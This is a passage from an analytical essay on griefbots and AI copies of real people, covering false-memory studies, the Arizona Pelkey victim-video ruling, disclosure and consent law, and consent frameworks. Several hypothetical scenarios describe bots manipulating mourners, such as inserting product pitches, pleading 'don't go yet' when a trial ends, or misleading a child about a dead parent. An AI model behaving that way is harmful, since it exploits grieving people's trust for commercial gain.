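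Speaking as the dead also has precedents. *Speaking for the Dead* (2026) compares public griefbots with ancient texts that communities composed in the name of dead figures, and with nineteenth-century Spiritualism, whose mediums passed on messages from the dead. These are better comparisons than the photograph album. They weaken any claim that the practice is a wholly new danger, but they don't make it harmless, and Doubao, unlike a medium, is available at any hour without a booking.

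The fifth step of Ward's argument, a factual claim about memory, is the weakest. The best evidence for it comes from people who weren't grieving. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 200 people watch a video of a crime and then answer questions about it, five of them misleading. Those interviewed by a chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who got the same misleading questions in a written survey. A week later they still held the false memories.

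A chatbot can plant false memories, and does so more effectively than a form. But the researchers designed the questions to mislead, and the participants had seen the video only once. Nadia's brother knew her for decades, so he has many real memories to check a wrong detail against. He will also talk to the bot many times, though, and he wants to believe it. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* lists suggestion, imagination, repeated questioning and confusion between similar experiences among the causes of false memories, and talking to a griefbot involves plenty of all four. The bot is most likely to distort things he half remembers, such as which summer the ferry was.

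Researchers could test this directly by asking bereaved people to write down what they remember before they first use a griefbot, and then logging everything it sends them. A few months later, the participants would see a mixed list of statements from their written memories and the bot's messages. A second group could spend the same time with photographs and letters. If Ward's argument is right, the griefbot users would mistake the bot's inventions for their own memories more often than the second group would mistake anything for a memory.

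Ward says the risk depends on design and isn't inherent in griefbots. A service that only plays recordings avoids most of the problem because it doesn't generate new sentences. A service that generates replies could show the source message beside each one, or state that there is none. Making the bot speak in the third person seems simpler, but participants in Manning and colleagues' study ignored that cue. Fewer customers will want a label the more it interrupts the feeling that Nadia is there.

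### Whether griefbots help or harm mourners

Almost all the evidence on how these chatbots affect grief is self-reported. Most of Li and Lan's participants said that the simulations brought relief. One participant, S3, had told a friend that she missed her grandfather, and the friend replied that what's done is done. The chatbot was always available and would talk about him as often as she wanted. Another participant, S17, called her chatbot a crutch.

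Several participants used the simulation to say things they hadn't said in time. S5 felt guilty because, while her grandmother was suffering, she had thought that death might be kinder. Talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven. "I know it is not real," she said, "but it made me feel so better."

Psychologists used to treat letting go as the goal of mourning, but many now accept that people keep a relationship with the dead, an idea called *continuing bonds*. Griefbots fit that idea reasonably well. The worry is that someone who can always get an answer from a griefbot will never get used to the dead person's absence.

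Users share this worry, though mostly on behalf of other people. In Manning and colleagues' study, one participant valued the conversation but thought that a grieving brother could become addicted to trying to get an explanation out of the bot. Another wondered whether he would like who he might become after months of use. In the Fudan study, S24, a participant who had simulated a dead friend, feared becoming invested in the bot and being hurt again. Errors were sometimes helpful in that study, because a chatbot that got a shared memory wrong reminded users that they were talking to a chatbot, and some stepped back. More capable models will make fewer of these errors, so users will be reminded less often.

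Neither study measured grief on a clinical scale or compared users with people who had no griefbot. Li and Lan recruited on social media among people already discussing digital mourning, and they required at least a month's use. This excluded anyone who found a simulation horrible and quit within days, which alone could explain much of the positive tone. The researchers say that the long-term clinical effects are unclear. The closest thing to a measured benefit they cite is an experiment in which talking about death with a purpose-built chatbot that didn't imitate anyone reduced people's anxiety about dying.

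Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026), in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, also rely on press reports about users and interviews with people who might become users, and stress how differently people respond. *Never say goodbye* (2026) objects to the question itself, criticising companies and documentaries for treating grief as a technical problem with a cure, which turns anyone who grieves slowly into a patient. This is a good criticism of marketing claims, but researchers still need to find out whether some users get worse, because someone who can't leave the house without consulting a simulated husband has a problem on any view of grief.

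A sensible trial would follow several hundred recently bereaved people for a year and offer half of them a griefbot. It would also separately analyze the people whose grief was severe at the start, because an average benefit could hide serious harm to a few.

### Who is deceived, and about what

Nadia's brother built the chatbot, so he knows that software writes the replies. He asks whether she forgave him for missing her last birthday, and it replies, "course i did, you idiot". If he now believes that Nadia forgave him, he has mistaken an imitation of her style for evidence of what she felt. S5 seems not to have made this mistake. She said outright that the forgiveness wasn't real, and she used the bot more as one might use an empty chair. The mistake becomes serious when someone acts on the reply, for instance by selling the family house because "Mum" agreed to it.

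The earlier evidence does not support such trust. Digital twins made from 500 answers by living people explained about 4 per cent of the differences between individuals on new questions. Neither griefbot study compared any reply with what the dead person was known to have said or thought, and Li and Lan explicitly set the question aside.

People who were never told that they are talking to a chatbot can be deceived. Nadia's mother, who is growing forgetful, might get messages from her daughter's old number, or a six-year-old niece might talk to Auntie Nadia on a tablet. Deceiving them could be quite easy, since only 6 of the 20 friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' game suspected an AI, even though they knew that someone might be impersonating the author. The IMPersona results suggest that the same ability would help a fraudster imitate a living person. A notice that the messages come from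 a chatbot prevents the deception for an adult who understands it, but a small child may hear "this is a computer" and still think that Auntie Nadia lives in it.

The voxdw essay summarises a 2018 argument by Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi that a business holding data about the dead earns most by showing them in their most consumable form, which may not be the most accurate. A company could make a stern father gentle to keep his daughter subscribed. It could also have the chatbot of Nadia mention a brand of tea, or write "don't go yet" on the day the free trial ends. Her brother would take the mention as advice from his sister, because the product is built to make him feel that he is talking to her. Neither user study reports a bot that sold anything, so this is a risk inferred from the incentives, not a documented practice. It would be hard to detect from outside, because each customer sees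 only their own conversation.

Mourners choose to use these products, but other people can also encounter an imitation of a dead person in a setting where its words count as a statement by that person. This has already happened in court.

### Christopher Pelkey's statement

In 2021 Gabriel Paul Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. At Horcasitas's sentencing for manslaughter in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which Pelkey seemed to speak to the court. Wales had written the script, and an AI that her family had trained on photos and a YouTube video provided the face and voice. The opinions in the video were therefore his sister's guess rather than a language model's, and she knew him far better than any model could.

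According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, the figure in the video began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It also called itself a true representation of who he was and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the statement. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* quotes him saying that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

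At the Harvard panel, Wales said that she had deliberately not made the avatar forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have. She kept to lines she was sure of. Even so, the judge heard a general statement of faith in the victim's voice and concluded that Pelkey forgave his killer, a claim Wales had been unwilling to make.

OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) quotes Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in the courts, who at the time saw no major legal or ethical issue with the video, partly because its audience was a judge and not a jury. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state argued on appeal that the video reflected the beliefs of a sister who was close to Pelkey and matched a statement he had once written. The state also said that the video clearly credited the sister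 and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings.

The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed on 30 September 2026. In *State v. Horcasitas* it upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. Because Horcasitas hadn't objected at the hearing, he had to meet the high bar of showing a fundamental error, and the judges found one. According to the lawyer Evan Brown's summary of the ruling, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026), the video presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. The real footage of Pelkey in the same video was acceptable.

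The court said that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own voice. The video included a statement that an AI had made it, but the court wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error." The court found that the video had played a part in the sentence but couldn't tell how it had affected it. Nobody can tell, because Wales wanted the maximum, the avatar talked about forgiveness, and the judge praised the forgiveness and gave the maximum.

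Wales disputes that the judge was carried away by the video. She says he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned it once, though the ruling's excerpts refer to it several times. Ten other relatives gave statements. She accepts the decision and plans to read the same words aloud at the new hearing, as her own. Almost the only difference between the two hearings will be whom the words are attributed to, and the court objected to the original attribution.

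### What disclosure rules require

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. It began to apply on 2 August 2026, and parts of it are relevant to griefbots.

A company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A company selling a simulation of Nadia to her brother could probably argue that it is obvious to him, but it isn't obvious to her mother or niece. The Act's preamble says that providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also intended for them. This may cover a service for families with children.

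Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must also mark the output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a *deep fake* must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, places or events and would falsely seem authentic, which leaves out text chat. It is also unclear whether a dead person counts as an existing person, which could matter a good deal for talking avatars.

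The duty to disclose deep fakes doesn't apply to people acting in a private, non-professional capacity. Someone in Stacey Wales's position in the EU who made such a video herself would therefore probably not have to disclose it under Article 50. Companies that breach the duty face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

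The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, but some states regulate companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and reminders every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. Both laws cover software that keeps up a relationship with its user, which plausibly includes griefbots.

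China, where Li and Lan's participants live, has required visible labels on AI-generated text, voices, images and video since September 2025. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (October 2025) described digital rights as varying dramatically between jurisdictions, and they still do.

These rules help people who don't know they are talking to a machine. They would help Nadia's mother, and they would make it illegal in much of Europe for a company to pass a chatbot off as a living person. They do little for S17, who always knew she was talking to an AI and wanted to know about the scarf. They would have changed nothing in Arizona, where the video's opening lines disclosed its origin.

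A statement about where the words came from would have helped in both cases, but Article 50 does not require one. The video could have included a note that Pelkey's sister wrote every line, although that would have defeated the purpose of using his face. A chatbot that tells the story about the scarf could add that the material its user supplied never mentions a scarf.

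## Whose consent is needed

Nadia's brother can have a chatbot of his sister because he has her messages, whether or not she agreed to it, and whether or not her friends did, whose messages are in the same archive. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) names three of the roles involved. The *data donor* is the person being imitated, the *data recipient* has the donor's messages or recordings after the death, and the *service interactant* talks to the chatbot. Nadia is the donor, and her brother is both recipient and interactant. The scheme has no separate role for the friends who wrote to her.

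### The person being imitated

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, of the University of Cambridge, invented three services that a company could already build and legally sell. One of them, MaNana, makes chatbots of people's grandmothers. In their scenario, Bianca uploads texts and voice messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years ago. The bot copies Laura's accent and typing mistakes, and Bianca enjoys it until her free premium trial ends. Then, while she is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order some from a delivery service. Bianca wants to say a proper goodbye to the bot, but MaNana lets her delete only her own account.

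Laura died before the public had heard of such services, so she could neither agree nor object. Bianca may be right that Laura wouldn't have minded, but Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue that this isn't enough, because a company mainly seeking profit may still use the bot in ways that disrespect her.

Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed a ban on recreating relatives and friends without their consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unworkable, partly because a company can't easily check whether a dead person agreed. They want companies to encourage people to give explicit consent while alive, and to ask the relative questions, such as whether the dead person ever told them how to handle their belongings. These questions are a weak safeguard, because the person answering them wants the bot and nothing happens if the answer is discouraging. The two also want a dignified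 way to retire a bot, on request or after a long period without use. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) says they require consent from the person or the next of kin as a minimum, which is stricter than what their paper proposes.

Some philosophers doubt that anything can harm the dead, but the prospect of being imitated after death can affect people while they are alive. If Nadia expects her messages to be turned into a chatbot after she dies, she may stop telling her friends what she really thinks.

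### The heirs

If Nadia left no instructions, her family are the obvious people to ask, and they may already have a legal right to her messages. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the parents of a 15-year-old girl read her Facebook messages after her death because they had inherited her contract with Facebook. But having software write more messages in someone's place is a much bigger step than reading the ones she wrote, and the right to read them doesn't obviously include the right to generate more.

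Relatives also disagree. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a chatbot that the engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained on the text messages of her friend Roman after he died in an accident. She released it to the public, and his friends and family had mixed reactions. Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his father, Fred, was available only to the immediate family and answered only with exact quotations from what Fred had left behind. A private bot is easier to justify when relatives disagree, because those who dislike it can avoid it.

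Heirs are probably better placed to object to an imitation than to authorise one. In January 2024 a fan released a comedy special in which an AI imitated George Carlin, who had died in 2008. His daughter was very distressed, and she had good reason to object even without knowing what jokes he would have told in 2024. An heir who authorises an imitation needs to know more about what the dead person would have wanted, and may also be the person buying it.

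### The people whose words are in the archive

Imitating one person can involve many others. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used for the Personal Imitation Game contains 434,085 messages, and the lead author sent only 38.9 per cent of them. The rest came from 2,949 other people, who sent about 90 each on average. Some were close friends who had since died, and while preparing the data he had to reread what they had told him in confidence.

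A builder can't just delete the other side of each conversation, because a reply like "honestly no" tells a model very little without the question it answers. Both fine-tuning and retrieval therefore give the model other people's messages, which it might repeat. If Karim once told Nadia about his divorce, her brother's chatbot of her could mention it. In one study, a researcher watched every game that involved the AI, ready to stop the game if the AI revealed someone's private information. It never did, but a family using a griefbot at home has nobody monitoring it this way.

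Wellyanto and colleagues apply Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*, which holds that sharing information under the norms of one setting doesn't give permission to use it in another. Karim agreed to tell Nadia something under the norms of a private chat, so by this principle he didn't agree to its use elsewhere. The same problem arises with OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages, because the other person in the conversation gets no notice and can't opt out.

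One proposal is to build consent into messaging platforms, which could notify the other person, let them refuse for a particular conversation and let them withdraw permission later. But the plugin reads a copy of the messages on the user's computer, which the platform can't control. Asking everyone in a ten-year-old archive for consent is also impossible, since many people have changed their numbers or died.

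Asking the people who matter most is more feasible than it may seem from the total of 2,949. Half of the conversations had five messages or fewer, and three quarters had 20 or fewer. The shortest three quarters therefore contain at most about 35,000 messages, or 8 per cent of the archive. A builder could drop all of them and seek permission only for the remaining 1,160 or so conversations. That is still a lot of people to write to, but dropping the rest would harm the imitation very little.

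### The people who talk to the imitation

Stay, another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's fictional services, contacts people who never asked for it. Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes a chatbot of himself for his family and pays for twenty years in advance. After the funeral, his children, Rebecca and Simon, get an email inviting them to talk to it. Simon ignores the email and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the bot. Rebecca likes the bot at first, then finds the daily conversations exhausting but feels guilty about stopping. The company refuses her request to switch it off because its contract was with Henry.

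Henry's own consent is very clear, but the result is still bad. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose *mutual consent*, under which the people meant to use a bot must agree before it contacts them and can leave at any time. They would also keep bots of private people off social media, so that nobody comes across a bot of a dead relative by accident. Morris and Brubaker suggest that such systems might reply to people but never start a conversation.

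In the remaining scenario, a dying mother trains a bot for her eight-year-old son, Sam. When Sam speaks of her in the past tense, the bot corrects him, and later it describes an upcoming in-person meeting. Both parents consented on Sam's behalf, but neither could foresee this. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend limiting such services to adults. They acknowledge there is hardly any research on how children grieve with such a bot, so the limit is a precaution.

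Some people who talk to a replica of a dead relative can't consent to it because they don't know the relative has died. Morris and Brubaker cite a report on Super Brain, a Chinese company whose replicas can phone or video call a dead person's family. Some customers use the replicas to avoid telling an elderly relative about the death.

### Conditions for copying a person

Daniel Dennett agreed to the experiment in which a model imitated him, but he also argued that governments must outlaw "counterfeit people". The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm replied to this kind of opposition in 2024 with a set of conditions meant to be acceptable to almost everyone. Copying a person is permissible, they argue, if

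- the person gives informed consent to the copy and its continuing use
- the copy has at least some positive value
- people who deal with it know that it is a copy
- its makers take appropriate steps to reduce the risks
- nothing about the situation requires the real person to be present

These conditions are jointly sufficient, and Danaher and Nyholm don't claim that each is necessary. A copy that fails one might still be acceptable, but that would need a separate argument.

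On their account of consent, the person must know who is making the copy and why, be able to try it before anyone else uses it, and be able to withdraw permission at any time. Each new use needs new permission. A dead person cannot do any of this. Danaher and Nyholm say that builders should normally get consent before the person dies. If they did not, Danaher and Nyholm suggest waiting a period such as the 70 years that copyright often lasts, because a person's interest in their own likeness probably fades with time. They allow exceptions, such as research on a well-known politician.

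A 70-year wait would rule out nearly every griefbot made without consent, since few mourners live long enough to use one. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), including Nyholm, instead judge each use by its possible harm and whether that harm is proportionate. They also consider permission to use the information, openness, authenticity and who has access, and let the importance of each vary between settings such as medicine and entertainment. This suits the variety of cases better than a fixed wait, but makes it harder for a grieving family to know what it may do.

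### What people say they want

*Resurrection Consent* (De Gruyter, 2024) describes an experiment by Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University. American adults read about a company that could digitally recreate a young woman who had died, and judged whether doing so would be socially acceptable. Versions of the story differed in whether she had consented. Iwasaki also asked participants about their own digital resurrection.

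Other surveys come from companies. Now Toronto reports one by Willful, which sells online wills in Canada. TechRadar's *Our mind isn't a dataset* reports EduBrain's survey of 3,000 people, and TechRadar's *AI Ghosts* gives survey results on whether avatars could ease grief.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iwasaki, US adults | Is it acceptable to recreate the woman? | 58% if she had agreed, 3% if she had refused |
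| Iwasaki, US adults | Would you want this for yourself? | 59% said no |
| Willful, Ontario | Would you want your partner made into a chatbot after death? | 76% said no |
| Willful, Ontario | Would you want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one? | 6% said yes |
| EduBrain, three generations | Would you preserve yourself using AI? | Yes for 33% of millennials, 25% of Gen Z and 10% of Gen X |
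| EduBrain, two of those generations | Would you do it to your relatives? | Yes for 27% of Gen Z and 23% of millennials |
| *AI Ghosts*, by generation | Could avatars ease grief? | Yes for 27% of Gen Y and 24% of Gen Z |

Iwasaki's result is the most useful because it shows how much the dead person's wishes matter to people. Even when the dead woman had consented, about 40 per cent of respondents didn't find recreating her acceptable. The questions in the company surveys are less precise, and the sponsors have something to sell or publicise. Slightly more Gen Z respondents would recreate their relatives than themselves, but the question didn't specify whether the relatives had agreed.

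Attitudes also vary between countries. Morris and Brubaker point out that addressing dead ancestors is already normal for many people in East Asia, and that companies in China serve thousands of customers. A rule based on American opinion might not suit people there.

### Silence, refusal and old permissions

Most people die without leaving any instruction about chatbots. If they feel the same way as Iwasaki's respondents, a law that treated silence as consent would let companies copy 59 of every 100 against their wishes. Treating silence as refusal would lead to fewer and less serious mistakes, because at most 41 in 100 would miss out on a copy they might have accepted, and their families would still have the letters and photographs.

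Asking relatives what the person would have wanted would help somewhat. But when researchers asked relatives to predict patients' treatment choices, the relatives were right 68 per cent of the time, and they weren't hoping for an answer that would get them a product. For someone who left no instructions, a reasonable compromise is a private archive that, like Fred Kurzweil's, replies only with the person's own words.

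The case for requiring consent is stronger when the person has refused. Suppose a mother's will says that nobody may make a chatbot of her, and after her death her children want one. They can argue that they are the ones suffering and that she will never know. But people keep promises to the dead for much the same reasons they keep promises to the living, and a refusal that lapses at death is useless to someone planning for their death. Only 3 per cent of Iwasaki's respondents found it acceptable to override a refusal.

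Her refusal would be hard to enforce, because the children have her messages on their own phones and an executor can't easily stop them from pasting these into a general-purpose chatbot. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's questions would remind the children of her wishes but not stop them. A specialist company could at least refuse to continue once a customer says that the person objected.

People may also have given consent before the technology existed. *Digital dybbuks and virtual golems* applies Danaher and Nyholm's conditions to digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony. A survivor who sat for a filmed interview decades ago agreed that strangers could watch it. That permission plausibly covers software that picks a clip to answer a visitor's question, because the visitor still hears only what the survivor said. It doesn't cover software that invents answers, which the survivor had no reason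 to imagine. Museums have a strong interest in letting new audiences keep hearing from these witnesses, but attributing invented details to survivors would also damage the testimony's value as evidence.

The same distinction applies to services that record people while they are alive. If a customer agreed only to playback and died before the company added a model that generates replies, nobody can give the permission that change needs. The company should leave that customer's recordings as they were.

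### Permission for words not yet written

Even a living person who understands the technology can't approve each sentence in advance. Suppose Nadia tests her own chatbot before she dies, and that 1 reply in 500 says something she would be ashamed of. If she asks it 50 questions, the chance that she sees such a reply is

1 − (499/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.10

or 10 per cent. Her brother, at 30 replies a night, would come across one after about 17 nights on average.

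When digital twins of living people were built from 500 of each person's answers, the twins' answers to new questions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their owners' answers. They did only modestly better than a model that knew nothing about the person. So when Nadia's brother asks her bot about something she never discussed, he will mostly hear what a typical person like her might say. Nadia should be told this before she consents. She might reasonably agree to a bot that retells her stories but refuse one that gives her opinion on the next election.

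Better prediction would solve this problem, but a model could then infer and reveal a person's secrets. Morris and Brubaker imagine a model that correctly infers from someone's data that they were gay, although they had never told anyone, and reveals it to the family. A person can tell a builder to leave out a known secret, but it is much harder to forbid a conclusion that the model might draw from thousands of ordinary messages.

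Consent is therefore more useful for setting limits than for approving content. Nadia can decide who may talk to the bot, for how long, on which subjects, and whether it may generate replies or only quote her. Morris and Brubaker also recommend that people decide which actions a bot may take, since future bots might do paid work, manage a trust or represent the person in a dispute over the estate. Poor prediction of the person's judgment would matter most in these cases. A bot that gave away Nadia's savings according to a typical person's priorities would override her own, which is more serious than annoying her brother by getting her tone wrong.

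Giving permission for a bot to imitate her doesn't make a person the author of its statements. Someone who authorises a biography isn't the author of its sentences either, and a biography at least carries its writer's name.

### The law on replicas of the dead

California's AB 1836 amended section 3344.1 of the state's Civil Code and has been in force since 2025. Anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a film, recording or similar work must get consent from whoever holds the rights, or owe them at least $10,000. This protection lasts 70 years after death, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and some documentaries. The person doesn't have to have been a performer, but their name, voice or likeness must have had commercial value at death or because of it. The replica must also be a highly realistic version of their voice or appearance. The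 law doesn't cover a text chatbot of Nadia, because her name, voice and likeness had no such commercial value and the chatbot doesn't reproduce her voice or appearance.

Section 50-f of New York's Civil Rights Law covers people who lived in the state when they died. Its provisions on digital replicas protect performers, meaning people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. A separate provision protects against uses such as advertising, but only for people whose name or likeness has commercial value. Both protections last for 40 years after death. In December 2025 the state strengthened the requirement to get consent from heirs or executors. Neither provision covers an office worker whose name has no commercial value.

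The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects private people as fully as famous ones while they are alive. Its preamble states that it "does not apply to the personal data of deceased persons" and leaves the matter to member states, which have filled the gap in different ways:

- France lets people leave instructions on the storage, deletion and disclosure of their data after death.
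- Spain lets relatives and heirs ask for access, correction or deletion unless the dead person forbade it.
- Italy lets certain people, including some with family reasons, exercise the dead person's data rights, and lets people block this in writing for online services.
- Denmark applies data protection rules for ten years after death.

These rules were mostly written to control access to stored data, and they don't cover whether a family may build a chatbot from messages already on their own phones.

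The regulation still protects the living people in Nadia's archive. It exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover her brother's use of his own correspondence. But according to its preamble, this exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for such activity. Karim may therefore have a claim against the company that processes his messages to Nadia, though she has none under the same regulation.

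China protects private people more directly. Under article 994 of its Civil Code, the spouse, children and parents of any dead person can sue someone who harms that person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Other close relatives can sue only if there is no surviving spouse, child or parent. China's personal information law also lets close relatives see, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise. Draft rules that the internet regulator published in April 2026 would forbid making a digital human from someone's personal information without consent. The Civil Code rule is weak because the relatives who can sue are often the ones who ordered the griefbot, and nobody outside the family can object on the dead person's behalf.

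Copyright gives private people a little protection elsewhere. The writer of a letter or a long message usually owns the copyright, even though the recipient keeps the letter, and the copyright passes to the writer's heirs. It can restrict copying of the text, but it doesn't protect a manner of speaking, and many messages are too short to qualify.

Company policies have filled some of the gaps, but not reliably. In 2023 OpenAI required a chatbot that simulated a real person, other than a historical public figure, to have that person's consent or carry a label such as "simulated", so a label could replace consent. When OpenAI cut off Project December, which it said had broken its safety guidelines, the service continued with other technology. Someone used Character.AI to make a chatbot, without consent, of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered young woman who had never been a public figure. After a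 public outcry, the company acknowledged that the chatbot broke its rules.

### Copies of living people

A living person can object to being imitated, and can often sue. In March 2026, writers discovered that the writing assistant Grammarly had been using their names in a feature called Expert Review, which gave users AI-generated comments on their drafts. Grammarly presented the comments as inspired by real authors, journalists and academics, some living and some dead, who hadn't agreed to this. The company first invited people to write in to be removed, then switched the feature off. The journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action over the use of people's names.

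Telling users that the comments came from an AI wouldn't have answered the objection, since few of them can have thought a famous novelist was reading their essay. The company was selling other people's judgment, which is much harder to imitate than their style, and the people named had no chance to check whether they would give the same advice. Letting them opt out put the burden on people who might never have heard of the feature.

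New York law requires written consent to use any living person's name, picture or voice in advertising or trade, whether or not they are famous, but most private people lose this protection when they die. Federal law is narrower. The Take It Down Act targets intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, and doesn't address a chatbot that speaks as a real person (Kozlovski, 2025, *Deepfakes and Beyond*).

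Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a procedure modelled on copyright takedown notices that would let people have unauthorised copies of themselves removed. It would work best against public copies, such as the Grammarly feature, because the person can find them. They note that building their own imitation took no model training or special hardware. A hostile builder wouldn't have the target's autobiography or personality test, but might have years of their messages.

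Danaher and Nyholm consider someone who makes a private copy of their boss for the pleasure of insulting it, as another person might throw darts at a photograph. They object that such a copy is hard to keep private and takes far more personal data to make than a photograph. Both objections apply more strongly to a copy of a former partner. Nadia's ex, who has ten years of her messages, could make a chatbot of her while she is alive, tell it to apologise, and talk to it every evening. She will probably never find out if he shows it to no one.
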